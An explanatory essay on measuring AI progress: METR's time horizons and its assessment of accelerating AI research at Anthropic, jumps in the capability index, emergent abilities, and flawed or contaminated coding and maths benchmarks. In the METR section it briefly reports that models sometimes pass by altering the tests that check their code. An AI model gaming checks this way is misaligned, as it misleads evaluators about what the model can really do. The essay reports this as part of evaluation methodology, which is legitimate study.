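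In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but calls the premise flawed, because it treats the time an expert needs as a measure of how difficult a problem is. People can take a long time over a task for reasons that don't affect a machine. Copying out a thousand addresses, for example, takes a person hours but needs little thought.

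METR partly answers that example by excluding work that is easy to divide, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The more general objection still holds, and it is a good reason not to read an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day's work. It is a weaker objection to using horizons to measure pace, because measuring a trend requires only that longer tasks be harder on average, and models do succeed less often on longer tasks.

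The human times are probably too long as well, because METR's professionals start each task with no background, and an employee who already knows the code would finish sooner. If every time is twice as long as it should be, the horizons are also twice as long, but the doubling time is unchanged. The doubling time would be wrong only if the times for long tasks were overestimated by a larger factor than those for short ones.

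### Why the doubling time depends on the starting date

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its measurements. It has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take people at least eight hours, up from 14. The table shows how long the 50 percent horizon took to double.

| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
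| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

(METR did not run the models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so the top row uses their old results in both columns.)

The horizon grew less than fourfold a year or about 17-fold a year, depending on where the trend line starts. Both figures are valid. If growth sped up, the long series understates the recent pace because it averages a slow period with a fast one. But picking a starting date after seeing where the line gets steeper tends to exaggerate the change, and short series give less reliable estimates. The new version covers only 14 models. METR gives a 95 percent interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the figure since 2024.

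The choice of tasks also affects the measured pace. Between the two versions, METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, although the models themselves hadn't changed. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and considers the new set better overall. Changing the testing software had a smaller effect, but it could still noticeably shift the estimate for a single model. On the old tasks, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate from 122 to 164 minutes.

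*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, puts the new pace at about tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning will by then take up a sizeable share of developers' spending on compute. A company that uses 1 percent of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold without buying more chips, but once the share reaches 50 percent, it can at most double it. On this view, the fast growth since 2024 came partly from a one-time shift of compute to reinforcement learning.

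### Why the measurements stopped being reliable

The forecast of a slowdown is hard to check because the tasks no longer measure the best models reliably. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The newsletter Understanding AI had already described this problem in measuring an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it solves, so that it can tell where the model starts to fail. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, so it was hard to say how high its horizon might be. The newsletter concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

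A rough calculation shows how poorly the longest tasks distinguish between models. Suppose all 31 of them take people ten hours, and β is again 1. A model with a 20-hour horizon would solve 67 percent of them, or about 21, and a model with a 40-hour horizon would solve 80 percent, or about 25. Doubling the horizon, which takes three months at the recent pace, would therefore add about four solved tasks. With so few tasks, the 95 percent margin of error on a score of 67 percent is about 17 points either way, which is more than the 13-point difference between the two models.

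The lengths of the long tasks are also the least certain. When METR released the new version, it had measured human times for only five of the 31, and the others relied on estimates. Measuring these times is expensive because it means paying several experts to spend two or three days each on a task that some of them will fail.

Cheating makes the problem worse. Models sometimes get a passing score without doing the work, for example by altering the test that checks their code. METR looks for such attempts with automatic searches and language models, and several people then review the suspicious ones and decide the final scores. In the example above, suppose the model passes 25 of the long tasks but cheated on four of them. The horizon is 40 hours if METR counts those four as successes and about 20 hours if it counts them as failures.

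Every way of scoring a cheat has drawbacks. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Leaving the attempt out discards information about the hardest tasks, of which there are already too few. A handful of such decisions hardly mattered when a model could solve nearly all the short tasks and almost none of the long ones, but they matter a great deal when a model's ability is near the limit of what the test can measure.

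The ECI has a better chance of keeping up, since Epoch AI can add any new benchmark that some existing models have also taken. But it still needs benchmarks that are difficult for the best models, and it can't score unreleased models.

### Inside Anthropic

Employees of AI companies are best placed to measure the current pace because the companies have unreleased models and data on how they built them. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR's researchers examine some of this material. METR published the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November.

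In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi reproduces METR's findings and its account of what it saw. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, records of efficiency improvements, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews with key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

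METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's summary that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years to October 2025.

Based on the index and other evidence, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The researchers did not all agree. Even 1.3 times would be an acceleration, though one too small to distinguish from noise on most public benchmarks.

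The estimate depends partly on which models it includes. In its documentation for a model called Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October.

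The measured speedup also depends on where the faster period begins. In the spring of 2026, after Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted lines to its index using more than one breakpoint. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a 1.9-fold increase. With the break at Opus 4.6, the next major model, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, more than fourfold. Mythos Preview had scored so high that a line through only the last few models was bound to be steep. Later models support a figure near two. They also count against the idea that Mythos Preview was a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, though thezvi thinks one could still make that case from the public models alone.

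According to Infobae, METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. This is a serious limitation because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. A company that doubled its efforts on such tasks could double its pace on the index while its models improved no faster at tasks that are hard to check, such as judging which research project is worth a year's work.

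METR also says the comparison period might have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20 percent faster than the pace measured before October 2025, the acceleration falls from 1.9-fold to about 1.6-fold. But METR thinks it may have underestimated the acceleration if AI is now taking over more research tasks.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, although compute could still explain most of the earlier gains.

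METR's best guess is that about 80 percent of the present acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though Infobae notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the added speed, Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate without AI assistance. People at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly helps researchers with their work and does not make fully independent contributions.

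Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, lists hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as other possible explanations for the acceleration, but says that these may have started it and can't explain why it has lasted. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

Money is harder to rule out as a lasting cause. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026. A company with that income can keep hiring, keep buying data and practice environments, and run many more experiments, none of which would appear as faster growth in training compute. METR could consider this because it had figures for headcount and several kinds of compute, but outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

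Todd also argued that AI assistance was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain Mythos Preview. He cited an internal survey of 18 researchers, only one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist. This suggests that the first part of the acceleration had other causes. It doesn't contradict METR's 80 percent figure, which refers to October, several months and several models later.

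Anthropic employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls. Those who used its strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and even an accurate answer about one person's work would not apply to the whole company. Suppose AI makes half of the work 12 times faster but doesn't speed up the other half, which includes waiting for training runs. All the work then takes 54 percent of the original time (0.5 + 0.5/12), so the company moves only 1.8 times as fast.

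There are also general reasons to distrust such answers. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI tools had made them about three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

### What outsiders can check

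Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

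Readers can therefore examine the case for a 1.9-fold rise on the index better than the case for the 80 percent, for which they must largely trust METR. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although the companies give it access to their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress, but it could also bring more regulation, so it isn't obvious which way the company would have wanted to push the result.

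On the day of publication, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though it is hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

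Anthropic has made commitments that depend on the exact figure. The threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The best estimate is about 2, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3, so the evidence fits either position.

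In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic's August assessment that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thinks those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also found that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

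Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. We cannot yet tell from the data whether it will compound, because about a year of faster growth would look much the same whether the pace had settled at a new level or was still rising. At a constant 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would make another 1.9 years' worth of progress in the next twelve months. If the rate rose by the same factor again, it would reach 3.6 times the old one. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress within a year. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis.

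## Testing a record of progress for jumps

METR's findings at Anthropic concern a lasting change in the pace of progress. Whether AI has also made sudden jumps is a separate question, which requires a rule for how big a step must be to count as a jump.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research project that studies how AI might develop, worked out such a rule for older technologies. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the steps. The researcher picks a metric, such as the height of the tallest building, and lists its record values over time. For each new record, the researcher estimates how fast the metric had been rising until then and converts the gain into years at that rate:

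jump in years = (new value − last value) / earlier rate − years since the last value

Suppose a metric stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years of progress. If the growth is exponential, the same calculation works on the logarithm of the metric.

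AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and "large" if at least a hundred. A researcher then judges the jump "robust" if the new point clearly broke with an established trend. Many jumps fail this check because the earlier points were also scattered, so a point off the trend line is weak evidence of a break.

The formula is simple, but the researcher has to decide whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential, and when it began. The researcher should also choose the metric before looking at the data, because there are hundreds of ways to measure any technology and some of them will jump by accident. AI Impacts instead collected about 90 suggestions of possible leaps and looked for measures on which they might show up, because it wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find. Its counts are therefore a loose upper limit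 on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends. Twenty of them had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one equal to a century or more. Twelve trends had robust jumps of a century or more, and ten events produced all of those jumps. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was about 2,000 years ahead in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean.

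Whether an advance counts as a jump can depend on the measure. Nuclear weapons, for example, were not clearly an improvement in explosive power per dollar. It can also depend on the shape of the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if that trend was exponential. But the sizes of large warships fit a hyperbola, a curve that rises faster than an exponential, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

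Two of the trends came from AI, and neither contained a jump of even ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in the ImageNet competition, which AlexNet won in 2012, a result many people remember as the start of the deep learning boom. Only two earlier years of results were available for comparison with AlexNet, so the ImageNet finding is much weaker than the chess one.

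Jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, which are desirable qualities, such as a ship's size, that fall well short of a product's whole purpose. Eleven of the 16 product-feature trends had a jump of at least a century, compared with none of the six trends that came closer to measuring a product's whole purpose. Six is a small number, but the pattern gives some reason to expect more jumps on a single AI benchmark than on a broad measure of ability.

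### The test on the ECI

The ECI is the obvious record to try. Epoch AI publishes it on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the edition of September 2026, GPT-4 scored 126.2 (March 2023), Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.0 (June 2024) and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, 135.8 (September 2024). AI Impacts measures the earlier rate from the first point of a trend to the last:

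earlier rate = (130.0 − 126.2) / 1.27 years = 3.0 points a year

jump = (135.8 − 130.0) / 3.0 − 0.23 years = 1.7 years

In an edition with data to December 2025, GPT-4 scored 125.8 and o1-preview scored 135.2. With these scores, the earlier rate was 3.3 points a year and the jump was 1.4 years, so "about a year and a half" is a fair summary.

This is far less than ten years. But AI Impacts chose its thresholds for records that can span centuries, and they are too high for a field this young. At 3.0 points a year, a ten-year jump in September 2024 would have required a score of about 161. GPT-5.5 Pro was the first model to score that high, in April 2026. The index gained more than ten years of progress at the old rate in under two years, but no single step came close to the threshold.

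The size of the jump also depends heavily on the choice of trend. The table shows the jump calculated with four rates, all from the September 2026 edition.

| Period or models used for the trend | Points a year | o1-preview's lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 20 months |
| Leading non-reasoning models, to February 2025 | 6.4 | 8 months |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 3 months |
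| Leading reasoning models, from September 2024 | 14.2 | 2 months |

Only the first and third rows use models that came out before o1-preview, so only they can show whether it should have surprised anyone. Their results differ because the first includes GPT-4's long lead, which Epoch AI puts at about a year. The third starts with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and covers only the quick climb that followed, when three more models set records within four months. AI Impacts generally accepts a faster trend once it has three points, so its rules would allow either choice.

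The estimate of o1-preview's lead also depends on GPT-4's score, which has a 90 percent interval of 120.8 to 130.1. If the score were 120.8, the earlier rate would be 7.3 points a year and o1-preview's lead would be seven months. If it were 130.1, there would be no progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the formula would not work.

The test gives an even stranger result for GPT-4, which many people regard as the clearest leap of the period. In a version of the index that Epoch AI extended back to December 2021, the best score rose from 104.0 to 118.6 in roughly the first three months, a rate of 55 points a year. GPT-4 arrived about ten months later than that trend predicted. Epoch AI warns that the early scores are very uncertain, and the result doesn't show that GPT-4 was a disappointment, because there was no usable trend to compare it with.

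### A jump or a faster trend

In September 2024, even an observer who accepted the slow trend could not have told whether o1-preview was a one-off jump or the start of a faster pace. Its score of 135.8 was consistent with both, and only the scores of later models could distinguish them.

| Later model | If the old pace resumed | At 14.2 points a year | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | 136.6 | 139.5 | 142.7 |
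| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138.5 | 148.5 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 140.6 | 158.6 | 161.7 |

The middle column was bound to be fairly accurate, since its rate was calculated from these models and others of the same period. The first column's failure is more informative. By December, o1 was six points above the old pace, and by the following August the gap was more than eleven points.

The answer came quickly partly by luck, because the new pace was several times the old one and the next big model came out after only three months. If the pace had risen by 30 percent, researchers might have taken years to notice. A researcher checking such a record one section at a time would keep finding small surprises, each of which could be noise.

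Jumps and changes of pace also often come together, so a single event may be both a jump and an acceleration. In 1987 physicists found a material that could conduct electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than any known before. AI Impacts estimates that this discovery was 140 years ahead of the trend, and afterwards the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41.

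Statisticians can test the whole record for both jumps and changes of pace, but the result depends on which of these they allow. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that had to meet, which rules out a jump. The best fit rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 a year after that, though the turning point could have been anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. April is five months before o1-preview, so the faster pace may have begun without reasoning models. But lines that have to meet must steepen early to reach high scores that follow a jump, so the date is weak evidence about the cause.

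Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did allow for a jump. It covered the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, checked how well they predicted the results of models from the next six months, then added another model and repeated the process. On the first three records, the best predictor overall was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, and a single straight line did best on WeirdML V2.

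The later data put the jump at roughly 4.7 points, the gap between Epoch AI's lines for reasoning models (137.3) and other models (132.6) on the day of o1-preview's release. At the slower rate of the other models, a gain of that size would take about nine months. Even with hindsight, o1-preview's own score of 135.8 is consistent with either line. It falls within Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the next leading model on both the slower line (about 127 to 138) and the faster one (about 133 to 141).

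The ECI therefore best fits a modest jump followed by a large and lasting acceleration. This pattern may not hold for every ability. Epoch AI points out that the three records that sped up are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

### Emergent abilities

Another argument about jumps compares models by size rather than release date. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. On simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over a wide range of training compute, but scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Extrapolating from the smaller models' flat scores would not have predicted this rise. If dangerous abilities can appear this way, tests on current models provide little evidence about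 what future models will be able to do.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Arithmetic tests usually gave credit only if every digit was right. This rule can make steady improvement look like a jump, as in the 50-step task described earlier. The table compares all-or-nothing scoring with partial credit on a ten-step task, again assuming independent steps.

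| Accuracy per step | Average steps right | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

On a ten-step task, improving accuracy from 90 to 99 percent per step adds less than one correct step on average, but it raises success on the whole task from about 35 to 90 percent. A model with 50 percent accuracy per step completes about one task in a thousand, so a test of 100 tasks will probably record a zero, as if the model had no ability at all. A model that gets seven steps right on average scores only slightly better.

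Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by how far each was from the correct one, and the sudden rise became gradual. Tests with more questions also showed that the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match. The researchers also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned in 2022 that exact matching could disguise gradual gains.

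This is a convincing explanation of many reported leaps, but it doesn't rule out real thresholds. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues looked for some in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) by training models of several sizes and testing them repeatedly during training. On some tasks, including a broad exam and school mathematics, the models did no better than guessing until their prediction loss fell below a certain level, which was about the same for every size. After that they improved steadily. The threshold remained when the researchers switched to scores that give partial credit. Because loss falls smoothly, developers who know the threshold can tell when a model is approaching it, but they can't locate it until some model has crossed it.

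In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues found evidence of both jumps and gradual change. They trained many copies of the same small models with different random seeds. On some tasks the copies fell into two groups, those that had learned the skill and those that hadn't, with few in between. The probability of learning the skill rose gradually with model size. The average over many copies can therefore change smoothly even though an individual model either has the skill or lacks it. A company that can afford to train its largest model only once will see just one of the possible outcomes.

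All-or-nothing scoring also can't easily explain all of the jump that Epoch AI found in 2026, because the ECI and the mathematics index both use S-shaped curves to correct for the way scores rise fast in the middle of a test's range. But this was a jump between kinds of model, which is different from a threshold in size. Developers changed several things in the same few months, including how much reinforcement learning they used and how long models could work on an answer, and Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes.

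The ten-step table also shows how a smooth curve under partial-credit scoring can hide an abrupt change inside the model. Suppose a model with 90 percent accuracy per step learns to find and fix nine in ten of its own mistakes, which raises its accuracy to 99 percent. Its partial-credit score rises only from 9 steps to 9.9, although it has acquired an important new skill.

### Sudden gains under a smooth average

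For someone who wants the task done, a score that gives no partial credit is often the right one, because a program with nine correct parts and one broken one may not run at all. When success on the whole task rises from 35 to 90 percent, a business can stop checking most of the work, even though accuracy per step had been rising steadily for years.

A broad average can hide a complete change in one ability. Imagine an index of 20 skills in which each new model masters exactly one more, going from 0 to 100 percent in a single release. The index rises in a straight line, five points per release, so AI Impacts' formula would show no jump, even though every skill appeared suddenly. If one of those skills is breaking into computer networks, the people who defend the networks would get no warning from the index.

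In 1919 a converted bomber made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. AI Impacts counts the flight as a jump of 351 years in the record for how fast a military payload could cross the ocean. Aeroplanes had been gaining speed and range since 1903, but the record didn't reflect this because ships held it until an aeroplane could fly the whole way. Someone could have predicted the crossing by plotting the range of aeroplanes, but not by plotting the speed of the fastest ships.

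## Checking whether scores reflect ability or preparation

A score can jump without a jump in ability, for instance because the answers were in the model's training data. It can also stay flat while models improve, because the answer key is wrong for the questions they still fail. Interpreting a rise in scores as progress requires first checking for six problems.

| Problem | Effect on the score | How to detect it |
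|---|---|---|
| Contamination: test questions, or close copies, in the training data | Too high | Ask the model for details it could only have memorised, or compare old questions with new ones |
| Flawed questions | Usually too low, sometimes too high | Have experts re-examine the questions, starting with those that strong models keep failing |
| Saturation | Gains look too small | Compare the top score with the best a perfect solver could get |
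| Training aimed at the test | Too high as a guide to other tasks | Give the model a new kind of test of the same skill |
| Harness | Either direction | Run the same model in two harnesses |
| Money spent per task | Higher with more spending | Compare scores at equal cost |

Contamination prepares a model for a test by giving it particular answers, and targeted training does so by giving it practice on similar questions. That practice can produce a real skill that is narrower than the score suggests.

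### Two audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of whether a model can repair software. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and its changes must pass a set of hidden tests. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, and OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting the score.

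OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. Most often, the hidden tests required details that the bug report didn't mention. In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix fails unless the programmer uses that name. In another, the tests cover three bugs, but the description mentions only one.

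Flaws like these hide ability. The 59.4 percent works out at 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the benchmark. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, an honest score could not go above about 84 percent, so a model at 80.9 had almost no room left to improve. (The engineers looked only at problems that a strong model often failed, so the rest of the benchmark is probably in better shape.)

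OpenAI also found evidence of leaked answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months.

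To look for contamination more systematically, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem for 15 turns, while another model judged how much they revealed. All three could recite parts of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's ID number to produce the corrected line of code and its position in the file. GPT-5 had the solutions and might have given hints, so OpenAI checked the worst cases for hints. The audit shows that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't measure how many problems each one remembered. A model may also remember a problem it could have solved anyway, so it is unknown how much the scores were inflated.

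OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the tasks (27.4 percent) to be broken, while human engineers put the number at 249 (34.1 percent). Many tests were again too strict. Others barely checked the requested feature, so a half-finished fix could pass. OpenAI now estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, and has withdrawn its recommendation.

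If every broken task had been impossible, no model could have scored above 66 to 73 percent. The best one scored 80.3 percent, so it must have passed some broken tasks, equal to at least 8 to 14 percent of all tasks. Lax tests, memorised answers and lucky guesses could all have helped. But broken tasks can't explain the whole rise in scores. Even if the earliest model had failed all 249 tasks on the engineers' list and the latest had passed them all, they would account for only 34 points of the 57-point gain. The other 23 points must have come from tasks that the engineers did not mark as broken. OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers on this benchmark, so much of that gain is probably real.

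### Wrong answers in the answer key

Epoch AI's FrontierMath shows that even a carefully made benchmark can contain many errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed its problems, and when Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. But in May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced a new edition that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 percent.

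Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part. If the right answer had been marked wrong on all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62 percent. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcement, says the correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. The old edition therefore still ranked models fairly well, but it was a poor measure of how much mathematics they could do.

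The errors also made models seem to be approaching a limit. When GPT-5 was new, Epoch AI pooled the results of more than a hundred runs by various models and estimated that they could solve less than 70 percent of FrontierMath. Its 32 runs of GPT-5 had solved only one problem that no other run had. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, those errors probably account for much of the apparent limit.

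In September, soon after Tier 4 was corrected, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on it, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). That score is consistent with 40 right answers on the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

FrontierMath also carries a risk of contamination. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and can see the solutions to all but 50. This access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on them. A useful check would be to compare scores on those 50 questions with scores on the other 250. If OpenAI's models did noticeably worse on the 50 and other companies' models did not, contamination would be the most likely explanation.

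### A ceiling that looked like a slowdown

Saturation can mislead people even when every question is sound. El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that AI research is producing diminishing returns. One piece of evidence is that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025, while annual research and development spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

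Scores can't exceed 100 percent, so gains on any exam must eventually shrink. A rise of 16.1 points from 44 percent removes 29 percent of the errors, and a rise of 3.6 points from 88 percent removes 30 percent, so the smaller rise is arguably just as much progress. On the S-shaped curve that the ECI uses, scores of 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 percent in successive years would represent equal gains in capability.

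An exam with so few wrong answers left can't show whether the pace of progress changed in 2025, but harder tests showed it speeding up. The ECI rose faster after the spring of 2024 than before it, and in December 2025 GPT-5.2 roughly tripled its predecessor's score on ARC-AGI-2. El Louadi is right that each year's progress has cost more than the last, which some would call a diminishing return.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

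Fixing answer keys and keeping questions private does not stop a company from training on thousands of similar questions. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed a series of tests with this problem in mind. In 2019 he proposed defining general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by how many it has, because a developer can train a system in almost any skill with enough practice material. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a generally intelligent system as one that can solve novel problems for which nobody designed or trained it. Two students may get identical marks for solving equations, but if one learned from three examples and the other needed three thousand, the first will do better in next term's subject.

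A task in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 test, typically shows three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule has changed the first grid into the second, for example by reflecting a shape across a line. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and has two attempts to get every cell right. Every task has a different rule, and none requires more than the basic ideas about objects, counting and geometry that small children have. People take about 30 seconds per task.

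ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but makes the rules harder. A task may combine several rules in sequence, or use a symbol whose meaning depends on its surroundings. People need about five minutes to solve a task.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player gets a few keys and a click, with no instructions, and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the lessons of earlier ones. The benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), scores each completed level by how few moves the model needed:

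level score = (human moves / model moves)²

The human figure comes from a good but not exceptional player among those who finished the level, and credit for beating it is capped. If that player needed 10 moves, a model that took 20 scores 25 percent, and one that took 100 scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that completes only the first two, as efficiently as the human, earns 20 percent. A model can therefore score near zero despite quite a lot of partial success, and modest gains in efficiency can raise its score steeply.

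ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from the published game logs that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the tests, reports that the average person solved 60 percent of the tasks on ARC-AGI-2.

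### How the scores rose, and what they cost

The table shows some of the main results. For ARC-AGI-3, the cost per task is the cost of the whole run divided by 55, the number of games in the set that ARC Prize uses for commercial models.

| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
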